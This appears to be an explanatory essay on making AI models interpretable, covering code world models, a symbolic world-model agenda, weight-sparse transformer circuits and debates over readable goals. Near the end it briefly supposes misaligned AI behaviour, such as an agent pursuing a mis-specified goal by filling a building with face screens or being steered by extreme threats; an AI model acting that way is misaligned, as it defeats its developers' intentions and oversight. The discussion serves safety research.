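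The code also does not explain the moves. Before each one, the search runs 1,000 simulations, some of which may involve ten random games each. A reader can learn that a move won more of these simulations than the alternatives, but not why in terms a player would use. Short rules can produce a game that is very hard to play well, and here the search works out how to play it. In some games Gemini also wrote a function to estimate how good a position is, and the researchers chose among several versions by having them compete.

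The rules of these games were easy to turn into short, readable code partly because people had already written them down. Gemini translated an English rulebook into Python and used the recorded games to correct its mistakes. Few parts of the world have a rulebook, so success at games is weak evidence about subjects like human text.

A program can also pass every test and still be wrong. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) finds that predicting randomly chosen moves accurately does not guarantee that a program is good enough for play. One reason is that some rules rarely apply. If a rule applies in one random game out of 50, there is a 90% chance that it never comes up in five recorded games, so the tests could easily miss a mistake in how Gemini wrote it. But a strong opponent may deliberately create the situation where the rule matters.

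Here readable code should help, because someone who knows the game can look for the missing rule, but it is uncertain whether they would find it. Most of the people who checked plans for capture the flag failed to notice what a specification allowed, even though it was short. The main text of Lehrach and colleagues' paper reports how well the programs predict and play, but not whether people understand them. It also doesn't give the programs' lengths, so it is hard to tell how much code a person would have to read.

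Other papers make similar claims about readability. *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024) expresses confidence that the approach will lead to interpretable agents, and the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes the programs as something people can inspect, replay and verify. People can do these things with code in a way they can't with a network's weights. But this is a claim about code as a format, and showing how far it holds for long programs would require experiments with readers.

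Programs become less suitable when the environment looks like the real world. *Code World Model* (2026) uses a program to track the state of a scene and a neural network to turn that state into realistic video. The program might record where a car is, for example, while the network fills in what its tyres look like. People can read and edit the program but not the network, so they can't read the facts that would have made the program enormous.

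### Ruthenis's plan for a readable model of the world

Thane Ruthenis, an independent AI safety researcher, hopes to avoid this division. In *Research Agenda* (2025), Ruthenis proposes a method that would produce a powerful model of the world written entirely in symbols. Reading the model would be like getting to know a vast codebase while learning new physics from a textbook. The model would have no goals of its own, and people would use its knowledge to solve problems such as making more capable AI systems safe.

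People can keep only a few items in mind at once, Ruthenis argues, yet they understand biology by dividing a body into organs, organs into tissues and tissues into cells. Each step is simple for someone who has taken the earlier ones. Ruthenis concludes that the world itself must allow this kind of description, since otherwise people could not rely on such descriptions.

Ruthenis would then use compression to find such a description automatically. The shortest complete description of a large body of data would state each regularity only once. If every cat has whiskers, it would store this under "cat" instead of repeating it for each animal. A powerful enough compression method should therefore discover concepts like "cat" and arrange them in a hierarchy. To keep the result readable, Ruthenis would measure its length in a language that people know, such as Python. The method could define new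 concepts or even a new language, but it would have to build them from Python with as little code as possible. Ruthenis expects this to rule out neural networks, because every weight would add to the length.

Earlier attempts to learn symbolic models failed, according to Ruthenis, because searching through symbolic structures is slow. Only the result needs to be symbolic, and the method that finds it could work quite differently. The plan divides the problem into three parts:

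- Learning a concept from many examples of the things it describes. Ruthenis considers the theory for this well developed.
- Recognising a known concept in a new form, for example when the words on a newspaper's front page refer to different events each day. Ruthenis had an idea of how to do this but no formal theory.
- Sorting raw data into sets of examples from which a method could learn concepts. In *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 3*, Ruthenis wrote that this had not yet received much work.

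Compression may not produce the hierarchy Ruthenis expects. In principle, the shortest description of a dataset could be the laws of physics, a starting state, and directions for locating the data in the simulated universe. That program would contain no concept of a cat, and nobody could run it. A limit on running time would exclude it, but fast programs often store the same information in several places. Short programs also tend to use tricks that make them hard to read. Ruthenis expects some of these problems and thinks practical adjustments could reduce them.

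### Objections to the plan

One commenter cited Legg's theorem to argue that a model could hardly be both powerful and easy to read. Ruthenis replied that Wikipedia is complex too, yet people can go straight to the article they need. This answers the objection, but volunteers organised Wikipedia for human readers, and the plan depends on compression to organise the model that way.

A researcher who works on learning programs from data objected that the plan seemed to need a revolution in that field, or even a complete solution. Ruthenis answered that a new approach can make a hard problem much easier, as the car made it possible to travel at 120 km/h without breeding faster horses. The researcher replied that people in the field had already used neural networks and hierarchies of concepts for years, and asked what Ruthenis would do differently. Ruthenis preferred to answer in private, so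 the public discussion does not include an answer.

Another commenter argued that a good model of the world needs goals, because only an agent that wants something has a reason to stop studying wrinkled shirts, for example, and study something else. Another concern was that a model of a world full of people would have to simulate them, and that a simulated agent might try to influence the model's users. Ruthenis replied to both objections that researchers could limit the data to one subject, such as biology. This would make the plan more realistic, but it would also give up much of the expressiveness that made the question difficult. A readable model of cell biology would be very valuable, but it wouldn't show that a readable model of all human text is possible.

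Ruthenis and one commenter also disagreed about the cost of human labour. The commenter expected developers to keep building unreadable networks, because computing power grows faster than the number of researchers. Ruthenis replied that the plan would automate everything except the final reading. The commenter doubted that anyone could develop such a method before AI systems could do the research themselves.

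Ruthenis's starting point also drew doubts. People use the grammar of their language without being able to state its rules, and experienced scientists often can't explain why one research idea seems better than another. Ruthenis answered that people can still retrieve and reason with every concept they consciously know, including all of science. The critic replied that science consists mostly of steps people have explained to one another, while the thinking that leads one person to a discovery may be much harder to put into words. A model limited to explainable knowledge would be at a disadvantage. The critic guessed, with great uncertainty, that a future GPT-10 that people understood as well as their own knowledge would be about as useful as an ordinary GPT-6.

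## Language models trained with few connections

Ruthenis expects that a readable model of the world would have to do without neural networks. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) keep the neural network but train it with nearly all of its weights at zero. This is OpenAI's attempt to build networks that people can read part by part.

A weight of zero has no effect, so it is equivalent to a missing connection. In a dense network, where almost no weights are zero, each neuron is connected to thousands of others and seems to serve many unrelated functions. If training leaves a neuron with only a few dozen connections, people may be able to trace them by hand. Unlike Steerling, a network trained this way has no list of named concepts, so people have to work out what its parts mean after training.

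### Training and pruning

The networks are transformers, the usual design for language models. A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each token. Each position in this list is called a channel. Each layer of the network in turn reads some channels and adds to others.

Some layers consist of ordinary neurons, which work on one token at a time. The others are attention layers, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. An attention layer calculates a query for the current token, and a key and a value for every token up to that point. It multiplies the query by each token's key to get a score for that token, and gives tokens with higher scores a larger share of the attention. It then adds up the values, weighted by these shares.

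After each small adjustment to the weights, Gao and colleagues' training algorithm keeps only the largest weights in each layer's tables and sets the rest to zero. It starts with a dense network and lowers the number of non-zero weights over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is non-zero.

Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code written by larger OpenAI models, some of it deliberately simple and repetitive. They also gave each network a table that scores every possible next token given only the current one. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, this table has about 4.2 million entries, but each is easy to understand, and the sparse weights don't have to store the same information.

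Gao and colleagues then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing some code. For each task, a pruning algorithm searches for the smallest part of the network that can still do it. The parts it can keep or remove, called nodes, are neurons, channels inside attention layers, and places where a layer reads from or writes to one of the token's channels. The algorithm freezes every removed node at its average value over the training texts. It stops at a loss of 0.15, which means giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. The remaining nodes and the non-zero weights between them form the circuit for the task.

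### The circuit for quotation marks

Suppose the model has read `print("Circuit sparsity` and has to choose between a double and a single mark. According to Gao and colleagues and the plainer account from OpenAI, the circuit copies the type of the opening mark in four steps:

1. The opening token sets one channel if its mark is double and a different channel if it is single.
2. In the first layer, two neurons read these channels and write to two others. Channel 985 becomes positive for either type of mark, so it shows that a string has started. Channel 460 becomes positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
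3. Much later in the network, an attention layer uses channel 985 for its keys and channel 460 for its values. Its query is practically the same for every token.
4. The attention layer writes the result to channel 83. A positive number makes a double closing mark more likely, and a negative number makes a single one more likely.

The words between the opening and closing quotation marks don't matter, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the opening mark has a score of 6 and ten other tokens each have a score of 0. Attention shares are proportional to *e* to the power of the score, so the opening mark gets 403 ÷ (403 + 10) = 98% of the attention. If its value is 1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, and the other tokens have a value of 0, the layer writes 0.98 for a double mark and −0.98 for a single one, and the sign determines the closing mark.

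The whole circuit has nine connections and 12 nodes, counting reading a channel and writing to it as separate nodes. Its main parts have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so 32 of them are unrelated to this task.

Gao and colleagues found that the circuit still did the task when they froze the rest of the network, and that the network became much worse at the task when they removed only the circuit. They also changed individual nodes by hand to test their descriptions of them, as part of roughly a day's work per circuit.

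Replacing the query with a fixed number across all kinds of training text tests whether it is constant. This replacement raised the loss by 0.000026 per token, while setting the query to zero raised it by 0.000147. Treating the query as constant is a good simplification, but it misses about 18% of the query's effect.

Gao and colleagues also looked at what the nodes do outside the task. Even in ordinary training text, the output to channel 83 is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero elsewhere. They chose this example because it is unusually clear, and some other nodes in the circuit also respond to unrelated things.

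### Predicting the model's mistakes

The most convincing evidence comes from a circuit for closing Python lists. A list starts with an opening square bracket, and a list inside another list needs two closing brackets at the end instead of one. An attention layer in the circuit weights every token equally, so its output reflects the average number of opening brackets per token. A later layer checks whether this average is high enough for a nested list.

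An average is a poor way to count opening brackets because it shrinks as the list gets longer. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give 0.2, but two in 40 tokens give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from a flat list with one opening bracket in 10 tokens. Gao and colleagues therefore expected the model to treat long nested lists as flat, and the unpruned model did. They could also make it close a flat list with two brackets by putting a stray opening bracket in a comment above the list. Dense models of similar ability also made mistakes on long lists, which suggests that they count brackets in a similar way.

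A description that correctly predicts a model's surprising mistakes is probably faithful to the parts of the computation that produce them. But Gao and colleagues studied only three circuits by hand, and they picked ones that looked simple. Even among these, the bracket circuit is much harder to isolate than the one for quotation marks. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the description leaves out another 59 channels and neurons with 1,217 connections.

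The third circuit tracks whether a variable is a set or a string. Gao and colleagues describe it only in outline. One attention layer copies the variable's name to the place where the code defines it. When the name appears again, a later layer uses the copied name to find that place and retrieve the type.

Gao and colleagues think someone could find the quotation-mark circuit by following its connections, without knowing what task to look for. They doubt this would work for the other two circuits. To understand a whole model, people would need to find circuits for behaviour that nobody had thought to test.

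### Circuit size, accuracy and cost

Averaged over the tasks, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with a similar loss on the training texts. Most were still far larger than the nine-connection example. In Gao and colleagues' comparison of sparse models of different sizes, the scale for average circuit size runs from about 500 to 4,000 connections.

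The models in that comparison had between 0.9 and 14.8 million non-zero weights. For a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Gao and colleagues could get both smaller circuits and better predictions by making the network larger while keeping the same number of non-zero weights.

The larger network does better partly because training can choose from more possible connections. A complete description of the model must also include which connections were chosen. By the formula for binary entropy, recording which 1 million weights are non-zero takes up to 4.7 million bits if there are 10 million to choose from, and up to 11.4 million bits if there are a billion. So although the larger network has smaller circuits and predicts better, the list of its connections takes more bits to record.

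Longer training improved the models' predictions but generally made the circuits larger. This may be because the models were learning more detail about Python, as 1a3orn would expect, but the experiments don't establish the reason.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to use. Much of this difference arises because chips are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered non-zero weights don't form solid blocks. Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second on such blocks, but only about 60 trillion on everything else. Gao and colleagues expect better software to help but consider it impossible for sparse models to become as efficient as dense ones.

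*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* also reports difficulty in keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Its abstract still gave this limit when the paper was presented in 2026 at ICML, a machine learning conference, and a later review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), repeats it. Mistral Large 4 has about 70,000 times as many parameters as the largest of these models has non-zero weights.

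Removing weights from a trained model would take less compute, but it may not have the same benefit. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) tested this on image classifiers and found that the circuits became slightly larger on average. The benefit probably depends on training the network with few connections.

A related method limits the number of active neurons instead of the number of connections. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small model on children's stories. Each of its five layers had 8,192 neurons, but only eight per layer could be active on any one token. To test how readable the neurons were, they had a language model describe 100 of them and use each description to judge which new examples would activate that neuron. Its judgments were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for a dense model's neurons at the same loss and 50% for guessing.

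About 12 neurons were typically enough to reproduce one of the model's predictions, for example that a hungry character looks for something to "eat". Each of these circuits explains only one prediction, whereas the circuit for quotation marks covers a whole task. The neurons keep all their connections, so it is easier to tell what a neuron responds to than why.

### Bridges to dense models

Since sparse models are unlikely ever to compete with the best dense ones, Gao and colleagues also tried using a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the sparse model alongside a finished dense model, with a "bridge" at every layer that translates the dense model's internal numbers into the sparse model's and back. During training, they also started calculations in one model and finished them in the other, penalising any difference from the dense model's predictions.

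In one test, researchers gave both models a string that opened with a double quotation mark. They then changed one channel in the sparse model to the value it would have for a single quotation mark, and used the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. In a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, the change also had the expected effect, but it was weaker.

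The results are preliminary and cover two hand-picked channels in small models. The sparse model is interpretable by design on its own, but it is a post-hoc explanation when used to understand a dense model. Rudin's objection that such explanations cannot be perfectly faithful then applies.

In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) avoid training a second model by approximating a table of weights in a dense model as the product of two tables that are mostly zeros. Each step between the two tables then has only a few inputs and outputs, so researchers can remove it and see what changes. At the same accuracy, the resulting circuits usually had fewer connections than those from competing methods. They applied the method to Qwen3.5-27B, a far larger model than any that OpenAI trained with sparse weights, but replaced only one of its tables.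 They replaced all the attention and neuron tables only in the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and had to retrain the non-zero values to keep it working.

### Whether pruning finds the real circuit

A researcher in a fellowship programme at Anthropic repeated the main experiment with models trained on short stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits than a dense model on two tasks involving pronouns. On a third task, predicting whether a sentence ends in a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The circuits looked readable, but further tests suggested that some did not show how the model worked.

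One task was to continue a sentence such as "when Rita went home" with "she", or with "he" if the name was male. Pruning found a circuit of about 10 nodes that did this well. The researcher then changed the right answers to "when" for female names and "is" for male names, which makes no sense as English. Pruning still found a circuit, with about 30 nodes, that was right more than 95% of the time.

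There was no reason for the complete model to contain a mechanism for the nonsense task. Many of its nodes push the output in different directions, and their effects normally cancel out. A pruning algorithm can remove selected nodes so that the few left together produce almost any answer. This is easier in transformers because they rescale their channels before each layer, which can amplify a weak leftover signal. When the researcher kept the scaling as it was in the complete model, the circuits needed to reach a given loss were much larger.

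Some nodes also changed their role. In one pruned circuit, a node responded to female names, but in the complete model it responded to male names. In another case, the complete model used attention to find the name, while the pruned version spread its attention evenly and relied on nodes that respond only to names. Someone who studied only the pruned version would misunderstand how the complete model works.

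The researcher also tested whether circuits from repeated pruning agreed with one another. The task was to predict the final pronoun in sentences like "when Rita was at the store, Leo urged her", where it refers to the first person. Every example used for pruning had one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed by using the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second. Only the first method works when both names have the same gender, as with Rita and Mia. The complete model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% in such sentences, so it can't have relied on the second method alone. Yet many of the 77 pruning runs that reached the target loss found a circuit that almost always failed on these sentences. The runs differed only in their random starting points and the order of the examples.

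The researcher concludes that the pruning method is flawed and that the results are weak evidence about whether sparse training is promising. The results also don't show that the circuit for quotation marks is wrong. The researcher set removed nodes to zero instead of their average values because this usually gave smaller circuits, but later suspected that averages would have been more faithful. With averages, even the simple pronoun task needed around 100 nodes.

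Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that their circuits fail a stricter test on some tasks. The test swaps two values of a node that supposedly mean the same thing, which should make no difference but sometimes does. One reason is that a signal's strength can matter as well as its presence, as with the average number of brackets.

This criticism applies more to the comparison of circuit sizes than to the study of brackets. The factor of 16 depends on what pruning finds, so a more faithful method could change it. The bracket study predicted mistakes in the complete model, so pruning could not have produced them. A commenter on the replication suggested that a better way to prune is to remove random or deliberately awkward selections of the supposedly irrelevant nodes, because a real circuit should keep working whichever ones are missing.

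Researchers can also disagree about whether two models share a circuit. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense and sparse models of about 416 million weights to predict steps in logical proofs. A dense and a sparse model seemed to use largely the same parts of their attention layers when a fixed rule broke ties between equally important parts. Random tie-breaking sharply reduced this overlap. The overlap between groups of connections was low in any case, sometimes close to the level expected by chance.

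### Descriptions of single weights

A circuit describes what some weights do in one task, but the same weights may do something else on other text. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) therefore looked at one weight at a time, across the kinds of text each model was trained on. They tested one of Gao and colleagues' models, a sparse and a dense model trained on short stories, and Pythia-70m, a small general-purpose dense model.

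For each weight in a sample, a program sets the weight to zero and records where the model's predictions change most. A language model then proposes up to 100 conditions that might describe these places, each written as a short Python function. One weight in the OpenAI model, for example, matters when the current token is "import" or "from". The program tests a condition by restoring the weight only where the condition is true:

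recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight restored there − normal loss) ÷ (loss without the weight − normal loss)

For the "import" weight, recovery is 100%. Restoring the weight everywhere except at those two words recovers nothing, so the condition accounts for practically all of the weight's effect. A condition passes if it recovers at least 75%, its opposite recovers at most 25%, and it is true for no more than half of the tokens. The last requirement rules out "always", which would otherwise be a perfect description of every weight.

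The table gives the share of non-zero weights for which a condition passed. To pass the strict test, a condition had to work reliably across ten new samples of text.

| Model | Same text | New text, strict test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, short stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense, short stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 0.4% |

Sparse weights are clearly easier to describe, and the gap widens under the strict test. The percentages are less certain because they varied by up to about 30 points depending on which language model wrote the conditions, though the order of the four models stayed the same. The ICML 2026 version of this work, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, reports 17–35% for the sparse models and 5–9% for the dense ones in its abstract.

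Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim note that these conditions describe when a weight matters, but not what it does in those cases. They also point out that the Python conditions depend only on nearby tokens, so they cannot express an idea such as "this phrase refers to a person". Some weights that failed may have a simple description of another kind.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim add that zero weights are trivial to interpret, and that most of a sparse model's parameters therefore have an explanation. If 99% of the weights are zero and 15% of the rest pass, 99.15% of all weights are explained. But this figure would still be 99% if none of the non-zero weights passed, and those weights produce the model's predictions.

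### How much of a model the circuits cover

A circuit of nine connections is a short explanation of one task, but its length is very weak evidence of how long a complete explanation of the model would be. If a model had 14.8 million non-zero weights and each of the 20 tasks had a non-overlapping circuit of 4,000 connections, the circuits would together contain 80,000 connections, or about 0.5% of the model. OpenAI says that large parts of its models' computation remain uninterpreted.

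Reading out all 14.8 million weights at one per second would take about 171 days, not counting the time needed to say where each one belongs. That is far less than 33,000 years, but the model has also learned far less than Mistral's and predicts mostly simple Python code. Sparse training can make some parts of a model easier to separate, but the lower limit on the length of a complete explanation still applies to the whole model.

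*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* cites the sparse circuits as progress towards fully understanding neural networks, a goal that some researchers have given up for more practical ones. Gao and colleagues hope to build readable models about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. They expect the circuits for complex behaviour to be so large that people will need other AI systems to help interpret them. They also think more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

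## Understanding the learning algorithm instead of what it learns

Some people in AI safety could accept that the most capable networks may have no simple description. They would not need to interpret an AI's knowledge of the world, as long as its makers understood how it learns, makes decisions and represents its goals.

In 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest AI safety researchers, tweeted about the billions of inscrutable floating-point numbers in models like GPT-3 and how hard it would be for humans to make them secure. In context, "secure" meant resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its developer's rules. Many readers took such remarks to mean that a better design was possible. In his essay *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, Yudkowsky also denies that safe AI is impossible in principle. He thinks people could probably build it if they had a textbook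 from a hundred years in the future with all the simple ideas that work.

Byrnes (2025), in *Inscrutability was always inevitable, right?*, asked what that better design could be. If its source code contained facts like "tyres are usually black", it would also have to cover exceptions, such as tyres of other colours and black tyres covered in mud, and it would grow as Cyc did, but much larger. If the code left such facts out, it would have to define a learning algorithm that finds them. That algorithm might be short and readable, but GPT-3's was too, and the model it produced was still inscrutable.

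Byrnes considered several things Yudkowsky might have objected to. Replacing the matrices with a causal diagram would not help if the diagram had 175 billion unlabelled arrows, each with a weight such as 0.034. Having fewer numbers might help, but an average adult knows 20,000 words, so a model with 175,000 parameters would have fewer than nine to store each word and everything a person knows about it.

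### What the training code tells people

Lillicrap and Kording make the best case for studying the learning procedure. Someone given a trained image network who knew nothing about training could use it for its original task and little else. If they knew the architecture, loss function and learning rule, they could change the network or build a new one for another task.

But the recipe omits what the network learns from its data. In Lillicrap and Kording's example, adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns often hold them and that they are red in a famous song. No learning rule implies any of this, so someone who understood the rule perfectly still wouldn't know what a system has learned about balloons.

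Understanding the code also doesn't remove what Stein and Raidl call learning opacity. They compare training to a ball on the ridge of a roof, where a tiny difference in position can determine which side it rolls down. The random starting weights can have a similar effect. Each adjustment also depends on the weights that earlier adjustments produced, and the whole course of training depends on the data. Researchers still struggle to explain phenomena like "grokking", in which a network begins to do well on new examples long after it has mastered the training examples.

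So a defender of the proposal needs to understand the learning algorithm in a stronger sense than people understand GPT-3's. They would have to know something useful about whatever the algorithm might learn, before it learns it.

### Storing concepts in a known format

One commenter replied to Byrnes that, before deep learning succeeded, people could reasonably have hoped for an algorithm that stored what it learned in an intelligible format. The system might contain a billion concepts, but researchers would know how it represented a concept and what it did with one. Another commenter imagined a module that turns observations into beliefs, a known method for updating those beliefs, and a separate procedure for choosing actions. Researchers could then prove theorems about each part and run experiments on it.

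At its best, such a system would resemble a library catalogue. Nobody has read all ten million entries, but anyone who knows the format can look up a book, correct its date or find every book by the same author. Developers could look up what the system had learned about tyres in the same way.

The programs for handwritten characters come close to this, but a format for all subjects would have to be much more flexible and might reveal very little. Byrnes's diagram with 175 billion arrows also has a well-known format, but its entries are useless to a reader because nobody knows what the nodes stand for.

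Lillicrap and Kording suggest a demanding test for any intermediate language that describes how trained networks work. People should be able to use it to write a strong Go program without training a network. No such language was available when they wrote in 2019. A catalogue that developers could consult but not write themselves would fail this test, but might still be useful for safety if its entries were faithful and covered all of the system's important knowledge.

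### Why a short algorithm might end up looking like noise

Three months before Byrnes's post, Cole Wyeth (2025) argued in *Glass box learners want to be black box* that even a beautiful learning algorithm would probably not stay readable. Wyeth thinks a fairly short algorithm for intelligence is possible, but expects it to learn and modify itself until its internal state looks like noise. Wyeth calls the argument "intuitive speculation with scattered mathematical justification" and says the more rigorous reasons for it seem to apply less widely.

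The broadest reason comes from the history of deep learning, where the code that trains and runs transformers is not very complicated but the networks it produces are. This observation covers only one family of algorithms and may not hold for others.

Wyeth also relies on Legg's theorem that a predictor able to learn every sequence up to a given complexity must itself be about that complex. A transformer's training algorithm is simple, but people mostly use the trained model, which can learn new patterns from its input. Wyeth suggests that this trained model is the predictor to compare with Legg's. Applying Legg's proven result to language models in this way is an interpretation.

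Another reason comes from compression. Mathematically, a file that no program can shorten looks random. Wyeth treats understanding as a kind of compression and pictures deep knowledge as a brain packed with white noise that only the right machine can run. This analogy fits existing networks badly. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* mentions a study in which researchers could predict as many as 95% of a model's weights from the other 5%. Such a network is far from fully compressed, so something else must make it hard to read. According to Lillicrap and Kording, researchers who compressed ImageNet networks could not readily get them below about 100,000 free parameters, and the compressed versions were not understandable either.

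Wyeth's last reason is a theorem, published by Manuel Blum in 1967, that some problems have no fastest program. For one such problem, given any program that solves it, another program solves it in at most the square root of the number of steps, on all but finitely many inputs. Where the first program takes a million steps, the second takes at most a thousand. A third program improves on the second in the same way, and so on without end. The theorem also holds for speed-ups much larger than a square root.

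A commenter on Wyeth's essay sketched a simplified version of the proof. Put all possible programs in a numbered list. The problem is to take a number *N*, run each of the first *N* programs for a limited number of steps, and report which of them finish. The limits fall very steeply down the list:

| Program | Steps if *N* = 5 | Steps if *N* = 6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 65,536 | 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ |
| 2 | 16 | 65,536 |
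| 3 | 4 | 16 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | – | 1 |

Nearly all the work for *N* = 6 goes into program 1, since 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ has almost 20,000 digits. A solver that has stored when program 1 finishes, or that it never does, can skip it and needs only 65,559 steps for the rest. A solver that has also stored the answer for program 2 needs 23. There is always another answer worth storing, so each faster solver contains a longer table. (The full proof uses a more carefully constructed problem, to guarantee that every possible solver can be beaten.)

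The example shows why Wyeth connects speed with complexity. The slowest solver is short and elegant, and each faster one stores more facts that follow no simple rule. But Blum's theorem doesn't imply that predicting text or acting intelligently is a problem of this kind, and many particular problems may have a best program. The commenter also pointed out that in practice there is a fastest solver among those that people can prove correct. Some programs never finish, but nobody can prove this from the standard axioms of mathematics, so nobody could justify storing that answer.

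For these reasons, a capable system will plausibly contain a lot of irregular detail, but a designer who valued readability could accept a somewhat longer or slower system that kept the detail organized.

Wyeth's more important conclusion is that a short algorithm is not necessarily safe. In the first stage of training, a language model has a one-line objective, which is to give the actual next token a high probability. But what the trained model pursues when people use it does not follow from that objective. Wyeth suspects that the simplest algorithms for intelligence would have the same problem.

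Understanding an algorithm deeply can still help prevent particular failures. Suppose an AI weighs every possible harm by multiplying its size by its probability. A stranger could then control it by threatening 10³⁰ deaths, because even at a probability of 10⁻²⁰ the expected toll is 10 billion. Designers who understand how the AI assigns probabilities could limit the weight it gives to such threats. But the commenter who raised this case observed that blocking one failure doesn't block all of them, and that people may understand a system well enough to know how it will kill them but not well enough to stop it.

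### Readable goals and unreadable knowledge

Several people in the discussion thought that Yudkowsky's ideal system would have readable goals and an unreadable model of the world. A system much more intelligent than people would know things they do not understand, so reading everything it knows would be hopeless. Its goals could be much simpler. In the standard theory of decisions, an agent chooses the action *a* with the highest value of

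Σ *P*(*o* | *a*) × *U*(*o*)

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes *o*. *P* is the probability of each outcome if the agent takes the action, and *U*, the utility function, is how good that outcome is. Nearly all of the agent's knowledge goes into *P*. If *U* is short and separate, people could check what the agent wants without knowing how it makes its predictions.

According to one commenter, the rough idea of early plans for safe AI was that a small team would discover the mathematics of how a mind can reason about and improve itself. They would write an approximation of human values into the code and prove that the system would keep its goals as it rewrote itself, even if the final version was inscrutable.

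AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, is an example of a divided system, combining a search through possible moves with neural networks. Suppose it is choosing between two moves. The search finds that after the opponent's best reply, the first leads to a position that a network gives a 61% chance of winning, and the second to one with a 48% chance, so AlphaGo plays the first. A person can follow the search as a list of positions and check that AlphaGo chose the move with the higher estimate, but the list doesn't show why the network rated the first position higher. That estimate depends on patterns from a huge number of games.

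A sequence of moves can also give people a false sense of understanding. Someone could search for continuations that happen to agree with the network's estimate and present them as the reason for it. The continuations might be convincing, but the network would have reached the same estimate without them. If AlphaGo relied less on its networks and more on steps that people can follow, it would play worse.

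AlphaGo's goal is completely readable. The rules of Go determine who has won, and programmers can write them down without examining the networks. Separating goals from knowledge is easy here because the goal doesn't depend on anything the system has learned.

Outside games, it usually would. Suppose developers want *U* to count how many people are unharmed. They can type "people" and "unharmed", but those words have no effect until the developers connect them to something in the learned model. The model may have no matching concept of harm, or its concepts may be only nearly right. If its concept of a person is closer to "a moving thing with a face", it might agree with the developers' concept on every example they check. But a powerful search looks for the actions with the highest score, and filling a building with screens that show faces might score very well. A reader would then misunderstand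 the formula even though it is short.

An agent with a clearly stated goal can also do strange things if its model of the world is strange. One commenter described an AI with the goal of making paperclips that believes it lives in a simulation whose operators will make real paperclips if it behaves in a certain way. People would need to read at least some of the AI's beliefs, as well as its goal, to expect that behaviour.

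As a remedy, one commenter suggested giving the system a goal of accepting correction from people, so that its developers could later repair a slightly wrong concept. But the commenter thought the concept of accepting correction might be even harder to find in a learned model than human values. Another commenter, who studies a theoretical agent called AIXI, expected trouble because beliefs could take so many forms. AIXI treats every possible program as a potential explanation of what it observes, and an arbitrary program has no fixed place for a concept such as "person".

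So developers would still have to read some of what the system knows. The proposal would need evidence that they can find the few concepts the goal mentions and check them in unfamiliar situations as well as ordinary ones. That is far less work than reading a billion concepts, which is a good reason to take the proposal seriously. It would also require a system with a separate *U*. Language models don't come with one, since training mixes what they know and how they decide in the same weights.

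### Restricting how people build a system

Another commenter defended Yudkowsky with a rule of thumb from engineering. To make something complex and secure, people restrict how they build it, rather than building it any way that works and trying to secure it later. Proving that software is secure can be fairly easy if programmers write it in a suitable formal language and follow good patterns, but practically impossible for an unknown program from the internet.

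The commenter's example was the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about a very simple procedure. Start with any positive whole number. If it is even, halve it. If it is odd, multiply it by 3 and add 1. Then repeat. Starting from 6, this gives

6 → 3 → 10 → 5 → 16 → 8 → 4 → 2 → 1

The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1. Some take many steps, such as 27, which climbs as high as 9,232 and reaches 1 after 111 steps. Computers have confirmed the conjecture for every number up to about 2.36 × 10²¹, but nobody has proved it for all numbers.

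Suppose a program takes a whole number, halves it if it is even, and triples it and adds 1 if it is odd. It repeats this until it reaches 1 and then opens a valve. The code is only a few lines long and every line is clear, but nobody has proved that the valve will open for every positive starting number. A programmer who needs a guarantee can stop the loop after 10,000 steps and open the valve anyway. The restricted program always finishes, as does every program in a language that allows only loops with a fixed limit.

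The commenter first overstated the point by suggesting that people can't prove even minimal things about such a system. Others objected that mathematicians have proved a lot about Collatz. For example, for every large enough *n*, at least *n*⁰·⁸⁴ of the numbers up to *n* reach 1. Another reader noted that computers have checked every starting number that fits into 64 bits. This correction supports the main argument, because it shows that the open problem is settled once the inputs are limited.

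Byrnes agreed with the rule of thumb and suggested another example. People who write their own program know that they have not put a secret backdoor in it, while finding one in somebody else's compiled program is hard. But even careful programmers make mistakes, and a common one is to accidentally let their program treat text from a user as a command. A restriction therefore helps only with the faults it excludes.

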